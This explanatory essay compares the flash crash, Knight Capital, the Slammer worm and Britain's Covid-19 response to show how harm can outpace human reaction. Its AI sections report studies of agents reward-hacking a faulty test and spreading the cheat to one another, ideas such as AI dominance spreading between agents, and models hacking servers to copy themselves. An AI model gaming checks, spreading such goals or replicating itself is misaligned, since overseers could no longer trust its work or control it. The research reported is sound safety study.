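The pause applied only to futures, and some of the most extreme share prices came after it. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting company Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and returned to $39.51 by 2:50. The joint report found that many trading firms had automatic safeguards that stopped their programs from trading when prices moved too far. Each safeguard protected the firm that had installed it, but together they removed most of the buyers, much as the relays in 2003 protected individual lines and brought down the grid. The remaining orders included "stub quotes", which were placeholders at absurd prices that nobody had expected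 to trade at.

### Cancelling the trades

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. The SEC initially counted 286 affected securities. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports more than 20,000 canceled trades and more than 300 stocks and funds whose prices had moved that far.

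This reversed the most absurd trades, but the cut-off was arbitrary. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold it for $17 did not. Cancellation also gives traders a reason to stay out of the next crash, when buyers are most needed. If a trader buys at a very low price and resells at a normal one, the exchange could cancel the purchase but not the sale, leaving the trader owing shares they don't have.

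### The dispute over the cause

Fortune (2016) reported wide criticism of the regulators' emphasis on one sale. CME Group (2010) replied that the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging, which the firm used to protect itself against losses elsewhere, and that the exchange's markets had worked properly. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that the data company Nanex found that the program had waited for buyers to come to it and had made most of its sales after the price hit bottom. Nanex instead blamed delayed price data and a flood of quotes. The regulators' own figures partly support this objection, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and about 40,000 afterwards. However, 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes was still a lot of selling in a nervous market.

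In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the next year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's layering program ran for over four hours on the day of the crash and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. Its orders made up 20 to 29% of all offers to sell, and it cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall.

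Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They favour the regulators' explanation, a large sale in an already unsettled market. Their draft came out before Sarao's guilty plea, but the plea doesn't settle the matter, because he admitted to contributing to an imbalance of orders, not to causing the crash. In 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still reported only that the trades "may have contributed".

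Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the practice of buying in one market and selling in another when their prices differ, as a cause of the flash crash. Arbitrage normally lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the study, prices in different markets stopped matching just before the crash, and the stocks that lost their links between markets first were the first to crash. If that is right, the crash happened partly because the markets had become less connected. Close links can spread a disturbance, but they can also help absorb it, as they did in parts of the eastern grid in 2003.

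It's also unclear how much the five-second pause contributed to the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this preliminary and acknowledge that the pause may have been necessary for the data to recover. The price turned within moments of the pause, so the pause probably helped, but the two possible causes came too close together for us to separate their effects using one event.

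### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Power Peg had once done this too, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight of the router's servers, but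 a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, a system at the firm sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the eighth server started filling customers' orders and kept sending more orders to the market after they were filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

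Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but were slow to diagnose the problem, partly because the positions collected in an account that also held trades from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show it and it wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. If the positions built up at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second, and an automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

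The engineers' attempted repair made the problem worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old code to run on those servers as well. Such a rollback, or return to an earlier version of the software, only helps if the earlier version works. Knight could have disconnected the router from the market before investigating, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do that, and the router stayed connected while staff searched for the fault.

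An earlier mistake had given Knight a chance to find these weaknesses. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems needed limits. An SEC rule adopted after the flash crash already required brokers to have automatic controls against erroneous orders and excessive exposure. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

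Most of Knight's trades stood, unlike most of the trades at absurd prices in 2010. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight's buying and selling had moved many other prices by 5 or 10%, which is unusual but believable, and the people on the other side had traded in good faith. Cancelling trades by price works when each mistaken trade is obviously wrong, but Knight's trades were ruinous because there were so many of them.

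The losses nearly bankrupted Knight (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013), and the firm merged with a competitor in 2013. But much of the money went to other traders, so society lost less than Knight did. Other markets kept working, and the failure did not spread to other firms.

### Price swings too fast for people

Many smaller crashes are over before anyone can react. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices for sudden swings and found 18,520. In each, a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo gives the period as January 2006 to February 2011, which works out at about 14 swings per trading day across the market.

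Johnson and colleagues compared these durations with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that their king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice something and respond. The sizes of events lasting longer than about a second followed a statistical pattern called a power law, but the sizes departed from that pattern when the researchers included shorter events. The researchers took this as a sign that, below about a second, markets enter a phase in which only machines set prices.

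They explained the change with a model in which N traders choose among a limited number of strategies. When there are more strategies than traders, few traders use the same one, and the typical price swing grows roughly with √N. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they have fewer strategies to choose from, and many pick the same one by coincidence. The typical swing then grows in proportion to N. With four times as many traders, swings double in the first case and quadruple in the second. The model reproduces the sudden jumps, though it leaves out much of how a real market works.

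Critics accept that the events happen but dispute the cause. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of them from four volatile months and found that about 68% began with intermarket sweep orders. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a trader can use such an order to take every offer on one exchange even if better prices remain deeper in the order books of others. Johnson and colleagues had argued against blaming a faulty rule because upward and downward jumps were about equally common. That excludes a rule that affects only falling prices, but not one that allows sweep orders, which can push prices either way.

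Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, looked for single large orders in 5,529 mini flash crashes among S&P 500 stocks in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of these events, one order that a person could have placed moved the price by at least 0.5%. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, which limits how well they could distinguish one large order from many small ones. About a quarter of the events had almost completely reversed after one trade, but about 30% did not recover even a fifth of the movement within 100 trades.

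*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), a later paper by members of the same research group, used finer data and counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar set in 2021. The increase is not good evidence of a trend, because 444 of the later events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a rush of buying by people who had bet against the stock. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, which suggests that the market was already short of orders when the jump began. Traders of every kind can cause such a shortage by cancelling orders.

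The critics better explain how most of these jumps start. But people can't intervene in a half-second crash, even if a person started it. The jumps usually stay small because a single order can only use up the offers available, and other traders then have a reason to return, so a circuit breaker matters most when those traders stay away.

### How trading halts work now

In 2010 a market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the flash crash stopped just short of it. US exchanges now use the S&P 500 and compare it with the previous day's close:

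| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Individual shares also have price bands, under a system known as limit up-limit down, which forbids trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies, and it is wider for smaller companies and at certain times of day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Accenture's share price could not fall to one cent in three minutes under these rules. Because the bands prevent absurd trades, exchanges have less need to cancel trades afterwards.

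If traders expect a halt, those who need to sell that day will try to do so first, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example comes from China, which introduced a system that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January 2016, the system's first day, the market hit both limits. It did so again on 7 January, closing within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that night. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. But investors were also worried about China's currency and economy, so some of the selling would have happened anyway.

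Market-wide halts stopped trading in the United States four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. A working group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own system. The American limits are further apart than China's were, so after a first halt traders have less reason to rush to sell before a second.

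Halting trading in some securities can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Arbitrage normally closes such gaps, but traders could not reliably value a fund, or protect themselves against losses on it, while some of the shares it held were not trading.

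### AI traders that behave alike

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Neither warning describes a crash that has happened.

A simple calculation shows why similarity matters. Suppose N programs each buy or sell one contract, with equal probability, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The typical imbalance between buying and selling, measured by its standard deviation, is

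√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 independent programs (ρ = 0), this is about 32 contracts. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 318, ten times as many. Regulators would need to know the correlation among real AI traders, which is hard to measure because firms keep their trading methods secret.

In a 2025 working paper, the US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat a laboratory experiment on herding. Each model received a private clue about an asset's value and could see how earlier participants had traded. The models relied more on their own clue than people had, and so copied the crowd less. However, instructions that steered them towards maximising profit could lead them to follow the crowd.

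This is mildly reassuring about imitation, but traders can behave alike without copying each other. The experiment gave participants different clues, whereas in a real market thousands of copies of one model might read the same news and independently reach the same conclusion. A trading halt would stop their selling for a while. In 2010 prices recovered because buyers came back after the pause. But if the same model directed most of the money and the news had not changed, it might resume selling when the market reopened.

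## The Slammer worm and misbehaviour that spreads between AI agents

An exchange can halt a crash because every order passes through it. The internet has no such central point. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Researchers have since found that AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another, and that some AI models can copy themselves onto other machines.

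### Slammer and Code Red

Slammer started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true total was higher, because their monitors could not detect every infected machine.

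Code Red, the best-known worm before Slammer, infected more machines but took most of a day to do it.

| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Machines infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Size | About 4,000 bytes | 404 bytes |
| Main limit on speed | Waiting for replies | Network capacity |

Code Red had to contact each new address and wait for an answer before sending its code. Slammer fitted into a single packet and needed no answer, so each infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. After about three minutes, the copies together were trying 55 million addresses a second, and growth slowed because they had filled much of the available network capacity. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) had already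 predicted very fast worms on theoretical grounds.

### Growth in a finite population

The delay formula given earlier assumes that harm can go on doubling, but a worm eventually runs out of machines. The standard equation for this is

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

where

- I is the number of infected machines at time t
- dI/dt is the number of new infections per unit of time
- N is the number of vulnerable machines, infected or not
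- b is the contact rate, the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time

The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected. At the start it is close to 1, so dI/dt is roughly bI and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln(2)/b. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives b ≈ 0.08 per second, so each infected machine reached a vulnerable machine about every 12 seconds. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of these contacts reach machines that already have the worm, and at 90% nine in ten do. The rate of new infections peaks at the halfway point and then declines.

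The solution is an S-shaped curve,

I(t) = N / (1 + e^(−b(t − T)))

where T is the time at which the worm has infected half the machines. For 75,000 machines and a single starting point, it predicts that Slammer would reach 90% in under three minutes. The measurements establish only that this happened within ten, and by then the copies were competing for network capacity, which the equation ignores. Either way, the worm stopped growing because it had almost nothing left to infect.

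### How fast a quarantine has to be

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated what it would take to contain a worm like Code Red. The simulation assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. The paper compared two defences. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so it needs a new entry for each one. Content filtering blocks any traffic that matches the worm's code, so one description stops every copy.

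To be cautious, they judged each defence by an outbreak worse than 95% of those they simulated. With every network taking part, blacklisting kept infections below 1% after 24 hours only if it reacted to each infected machine within 20 minutes, while filtering could take up to two hours to react and achieve the same result.

The equation explains the 20 minutes. There are 2^32 possible addresses, so a machine that tries ten a second finds one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines about every

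2^32 / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,193 seconds

or just under 20 minutes. If the network blocks infected machines sooner than that, each infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. In symbols, a reaction time R works if bR < 1. (The simulated worm was faster than the real Code Red, whose doubling time implies a new victim every 53 minutes.)

Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, blacklisting had to begin within three minutes to hold infections to 10%, and filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, filtering had to begin within two minutes. Slammer made more attempts than that but had fewer machines to find. Because b depends on the attempt rate multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines, Slammer was equivalent to a worm making about 830 attempts a second in the simulation, so filters everywhere would have had to act within two to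 three minutes. Many sites began filtering within an hour, which could reasonably have been called quick at the time, but this only relieved the congestion and did not limit the spread.

The share of the network that filters cover matters as much as how fast they react. With a two-hour reaction time, filters on three-quarters of customer networks still let the Code Red-like worm reach over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers held it below 5%, because most traffic crosses those networks. But against a worm making 100 infection attempts a second, filters at even the 100 largest providers could not hold infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Those filters covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest.

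Moore and colleagues concluded that defences must detect and block a worm automatically and within minutes. They doubted that administrators could routinely intervene in less than a day. During the Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days for most machines to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

Automatic blocking can itself do harm when it stops legitimate activity. Slammer was easy to block safely because it used a channel that carried little other important traffic. Moore and colleagues warned that if it had spread through ordinary web traffic, filtering could have done more damage than the worm.

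### Patching beforehand and repairing afterwards

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw months before Slammer appeared. A patched machine was immune whether or not anyone noticed the worm, so owners had months to protect their machines rather than minutes. Patching also slows a worm down, because its random attempts find fewer victims. If half the owners patch, the number of vulnerable machines, N, falls by half and the doubling time doubles. Slammer's doubling time would have risen to 17 seconds, still far too fast for people to respond, so patching would have helped mainly by protecting the patched machines themselves.

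The damage was repairable because Slammer carried no destructive code. Its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble with data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Filtering cleared the traffic, and owners could then clean and patch their machines. Two weeks earlier, *The Phoenix Recovery System* (Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2003) had defined an internet catastrophe as an event in which a worm or virus destroys data on a significant percentage of connected computers. Slammer spread widely enough to cause serious data loss, which was avoided only because its author hadn't written it to delete anything.

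The flood of traffic also made Slammer easy to notice. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if the worm had stopped after ten minutes, it could have stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and some owners might never have found out.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams often read each other's output, which gives bad behaviour a way to spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied one such behaviour, reward hacking, in which an AI model passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

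Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

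Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

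The epidemic comparison holds in one respect, because contact with cheating raises the rate of cheating. The network figures alone would be weak evidence of cause, since neighbouring agents may cheat for a shared reason. In Vaid's controlled experiments, which are stronger evidence, adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record raised cheating from 9% to 86% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another.

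But the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

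### Where the epidemic comparison fails

A worm cannot start on a machine that nothing has infected. In the equation, if I is zero, dI/dt is zero too. Agents can start cheating by themselves, and copies of one model are likely to do so in the same circumstances. A better equation for them would be

dI/dt = (a + bI/N)(N − I)

where I now counts cheating agents and a is the rate at which an honest agent starts cheating without seeing another do it. With a = 0 this is the worm equation again. Isolating the agents removes b but leaves a untouched.

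In Vaid's team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to read. The cause was a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. In the large networks, 11% of agents also cheated in the first round. That is about 21 agents per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Vaid found that seeing honest teammates fail the test could also prompt cheating, which may account for some of the cheaters who were not its neighbours.

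Agents are also much easier to cure than people or computers. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation takes seconds, but the cheat stays in the shared record, and the next agent to read the record may copy it.

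Catching the cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings worked better, provided they came early. After an honest agent warned others about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if it had accepted it. Much of the chance to stop the copying was therefore lost once the system accepted a cheat, although a later line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before a system accepts any work, which would serve much the same purpose as a patch.

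Agents can spread goals as well as methods. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an idea and a drive to pass it on. Some ideas spread through teams of coding agents, including the belief that AI should dominate humans, though several models resisted that belief entirely. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. If each contact passes an idea on with probability p, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p others. If p is 16%, that means at least seven. The threshold is the same in the quarantine simulations, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other.

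An idea also changes as agents restate it in their own words, and many harmful ideas became milder after several exchanges. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited for now.

### AI models that copy themselves

Resetting an agent works only while its operator controls the machine it runs on. An AI model that copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other people's computers would be closer to a true worm. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed agents to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both copied a publicly available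 model because they could not access their own weights. A small model that anyone can download copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration it spread to three more machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, a pace similar to Code Red's. But each target server had one easy flaw, no real defences and the expensive processors that these models need, and the agent knew where to find the servers. Few servers on the internet have such processors, so N is small at present. The experiment tested only whether the agent could copy itself. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no AI system try this spontaneously in its tests, though a person could release such a system on purpose.

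Processors may not remain an obstacle for long. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported for Anthropic that small models could be months away from spreading across cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They expect a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, a worm would need about seven weeks to grow from one device to 75,000, which would give people plenty of time to decide how to respond. Removing the worm would be harder, because there is no central place to switch it off.

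Slammer depended on a single flaw, so a single patch stopped it. The research group CleverHans has built a prototype worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine it reaches (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, Scientific American). No single patch would protect every target from such a worm. If its code also varied from copy to copy, content filtering would work no better than blacklisting, and the time to respond in the quarantine simulations would shrink from two hours to 20 minutes.

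It is less clear whether these systems would evolve as they spread. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can reproduce, improve under selection and adapt to narrow niches. But selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a model can cut its own rate to zero, which may stop it from evolving further. Large models still can't reproduce by teaching their offspring because it is too difficult and expensive.

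GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small sample of experts on how much damage to expect. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack in 2026 would cost $10 billion or more roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available. The experts disagreed about which restrictions on releasing AI models would reduce the risk most.

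## Late decisions after early warnings: Covid-19 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Harm that doubles every few days can give people weeks to respond. Britain and the United States had weeks of warning in early 2020, but both acted late against Covid-19. The US aviation regulator had longer after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. It predicted more crashes in its own analysis, but the aircraft stayed in service until another one crashed 132 days later.

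### Four delays between a warning and a decision

Decision latency has four parts, each of which ends when something happens:

1. The warning reaches somebody who can interpret it.
2. That person believes it.
3. It reaches somebody with the authority to act.
4. That person acts.

Institutions can fail to notice a warning, to believe it or to act on it in time. Nobody read Knight Capital's 97 warning emails. In Ohio, FirstEnergy's operators spent about an hour explaining away phone calls from neighbouring utilities. The specialists who had a patch for the Patriot missile battery accepted that the fault was real but put off the repair.

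The delays also have different remedies. Better monitoring shortens the first delay but may do nothing for the rest. A legal deadline for reporting AI incidents gets a warning to a regulator sooner, but the regulator still has to believe it and decide what to do.

### Britain, January to March 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of December 2019 | First official reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China |
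| 10 January 2020 | Scientists release the genome of the virus |
| 5 March | First death in England; scientific advisers tell the government to plan for social restrictions |
| 12 March | The government tells people with a persistent cough or fever to isolate |
| 16 March | The government announces wider, voluntary restrictions |
| 18 March | The Chief Medical Officer warns that London's intensive care beds could be full in 15 days |
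| 20 March | Government modellers estimate that intensive care cases are doubling every three to five days |
| 23 March | The government orders a national lockdown |

Scientists identified the Covid-19 virus within days of the first reports and published its genome on 10 January, according to *Chapter 1*, the UK government's technical account of the virus. The UK's lockdown began 73 days later.

Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic. In her November 2025 report on these decisions, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she called the response "too little, too late" and February "a lost month". All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. They still did not plan as though this might happen, and they failed to see how urgent the threat was, partly because of misleading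 assurances that the country was well prepared.

The people at the top also took time to engage with the warning. Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the emergency committee Cobra in February, and government activity slowed over the school half-term holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). In March the Cheltenham horse racing festival went ahead, and Atlético Madrid supporters flew from Spain to a football match in Liverpool, as the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* recounts.

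Some of the hesitation came from the advisers. Containment, the policy of isolating cases and tracing their contacts, had failed by 12 March, but the advisers did not recommend abandoning it because they did not know how far the virus had spread. According to Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, the inquiry also found that Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment. Whitty's office defended the advice in a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). It denied that Whitty and the Chief Scientific Adviser had disagreed significantly about the timing of the lockdown, and noted that the scientific advisory group, SAGE, had told ministers on 5 March to plan for restrictions. This was weaker than advice to impose restrictions, however, and Hallett found that no government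 had planned for a lockdown, so they had to design one in a hurry when they decided they needed it.

Better information alone would not have prevented the delay. By the autumn of 2020, scientists understood the virus, testing had expanded and a second wave was widely expected. Hallett found that the governments still repeated many of the same mistakes, and called this "inexcusable". Ministers in England did not impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October, and a longer one followed on 5 November. Unlike an electrical circuit breaker, which trips automatically, a circuit breaker lockdown starts only when ministers agree to it, so it does not shorten their deliberations.

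### The deadline that had already passed

A paper that Whitty sent to the Prime Minister on 18 March shows how little time remained (published in evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). London had 800 intensive care beds, and Covid-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them, so three doublings would fill them all. At the paper's assumed doubling time of five or six days, that would take about 15 days, until 2 April.

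Two days later the government's modelling group, in SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), put the doubling time in intensive care at three to five days. It also warned that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions, because people who were already infected would go on falling ill. Subtracting that lag from the date on which the beds would fill gives the last day on which new measures could have kept London within its normal capacity:

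| Time for measures to take effect | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 19 March | 13 March |
| 3 weeks | 12 March | 6 March |

All four dates fall before the lockdown. By Whitty's figures, ministers had at most a day to act, and with a three-day doubling time they were already too late when they read the paper. Missing these dates did not make a collapse certain, because hospitals could add beds and the voluntary measures of 16 March may have helped. But twice as many beds would have lasted only one more doubling, or three to five days.

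The lag also hides the size of the problem. With two weeks between infection and intensive care, the number of new infections is about seven times higher by the time patients arrive if infections double every five days, and 25 times higher if they double every three. Officials who waited for the hospital figures to look alarming were judging the epidemic by its size two weeks earlier.

### Why isolating the sick did not work

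Containment had stopped SARS, a related disease, in 2003. Whether it can work depends on how many people each case infects and when.

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. As with computer worms, an outbreak grows only if this number is above 1. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that R₀ was 2.8 in England. At that rate, one case leads to about 30,000 new cases in the tenth generation of infection. By 16 April, the lockdown had reduced the average number of people each infected person actually infected to 0.68. At that rate, 1,000 cases lead to only about 21 in the tenth generation.

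Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, gave an approximate formula for the doubling time at the start of an outbreak:

d ≈ ln(2) × T / (R₀ − 1)

Here T is the average time between one person's infection and the infections they cause. The doubling time depends on how far the reproduction number exceeds 1. Measures that reduce the reproduction number from 2.8 to 1.9 halve that excess, which doubles both the doubling time and the response window, although the epidemic still grows.

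Fraser and colleagues then asked when isolating sick people would be enough to stop an outbreak. Let θ be the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms, either because they haven't developed any yet or because they never will. Isolation can't prevent this part, since nobody knows whom to isolate. Let ε be the share of the remaining transmission that it does prevent. Each case then infects, on average,

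R₀θ + R₀(1 − θ)(1 − ε)

other people. With perfect isolation ε is 1, the second term disappears, and the outbreak dies out only if R₀θ is below 1, which means

θ < 1/R₀

In other words, isolation works if each person infects fewer than one other before symptoms appear.

SARS passed this test easily. Fraser and colleagues estimated that less than 11% of its transmission happened before symptoms and that R₀ was between 2 and 4 in Hong Kong. If R₀ was 3, perfect isolation would have cut the average number of people each case infected to 0.33 or less, and isolation that was 75% effective would have been just enough to contain the outbreak. For pandemic influenza, they estimated that θ was between 30% and 50% and predicted that the disease would be hard to control with isolation and contact tracing.

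For Covid-19, an R₀ of 2.8 puts the limit on transmission before symptoms at 36%. If the share were 40%, even perfect isolation would leave each case infecting 1.12 others, and the outbreak would keep growing. People with SARS could show symptoms before they became infectious, while people with Covid-19 could infect others first. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that this difference explains why SARS was far easier to control. Real tracing is also slower and less complete than the ideal. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a simulation in which, with R₀ above 2.5, isolation and tracing succeeded when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms.

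Slow isolation has the same effect as a higher θ, because sick people keep infecting others until they are isolated. Patients in Hong Kong still took two days or more to reach hospital during the SARS outbreak. Health workers could tolerate that delay because the amount of virus in a patient peaked five to ten days after the illness began.

Containment relied on symptoms to reveal infections, and the absence of symptoms misled British officials much as the absence of alarms had misled the operators in Ohio. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes and delayed lockdown* (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that the failure to assume asymptomatic spread hid how far the virus had travelled.

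### What a week was worth

Hallett concluded that a lockdown one week earlier could have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate came from Knock and colleagues. They built a model of infection in England's seven health service regions, including hospitals and care homes, and fitted it to data on deaths, tests, admissions and antibodies. Then they ran it again with different dates for the lockdown:

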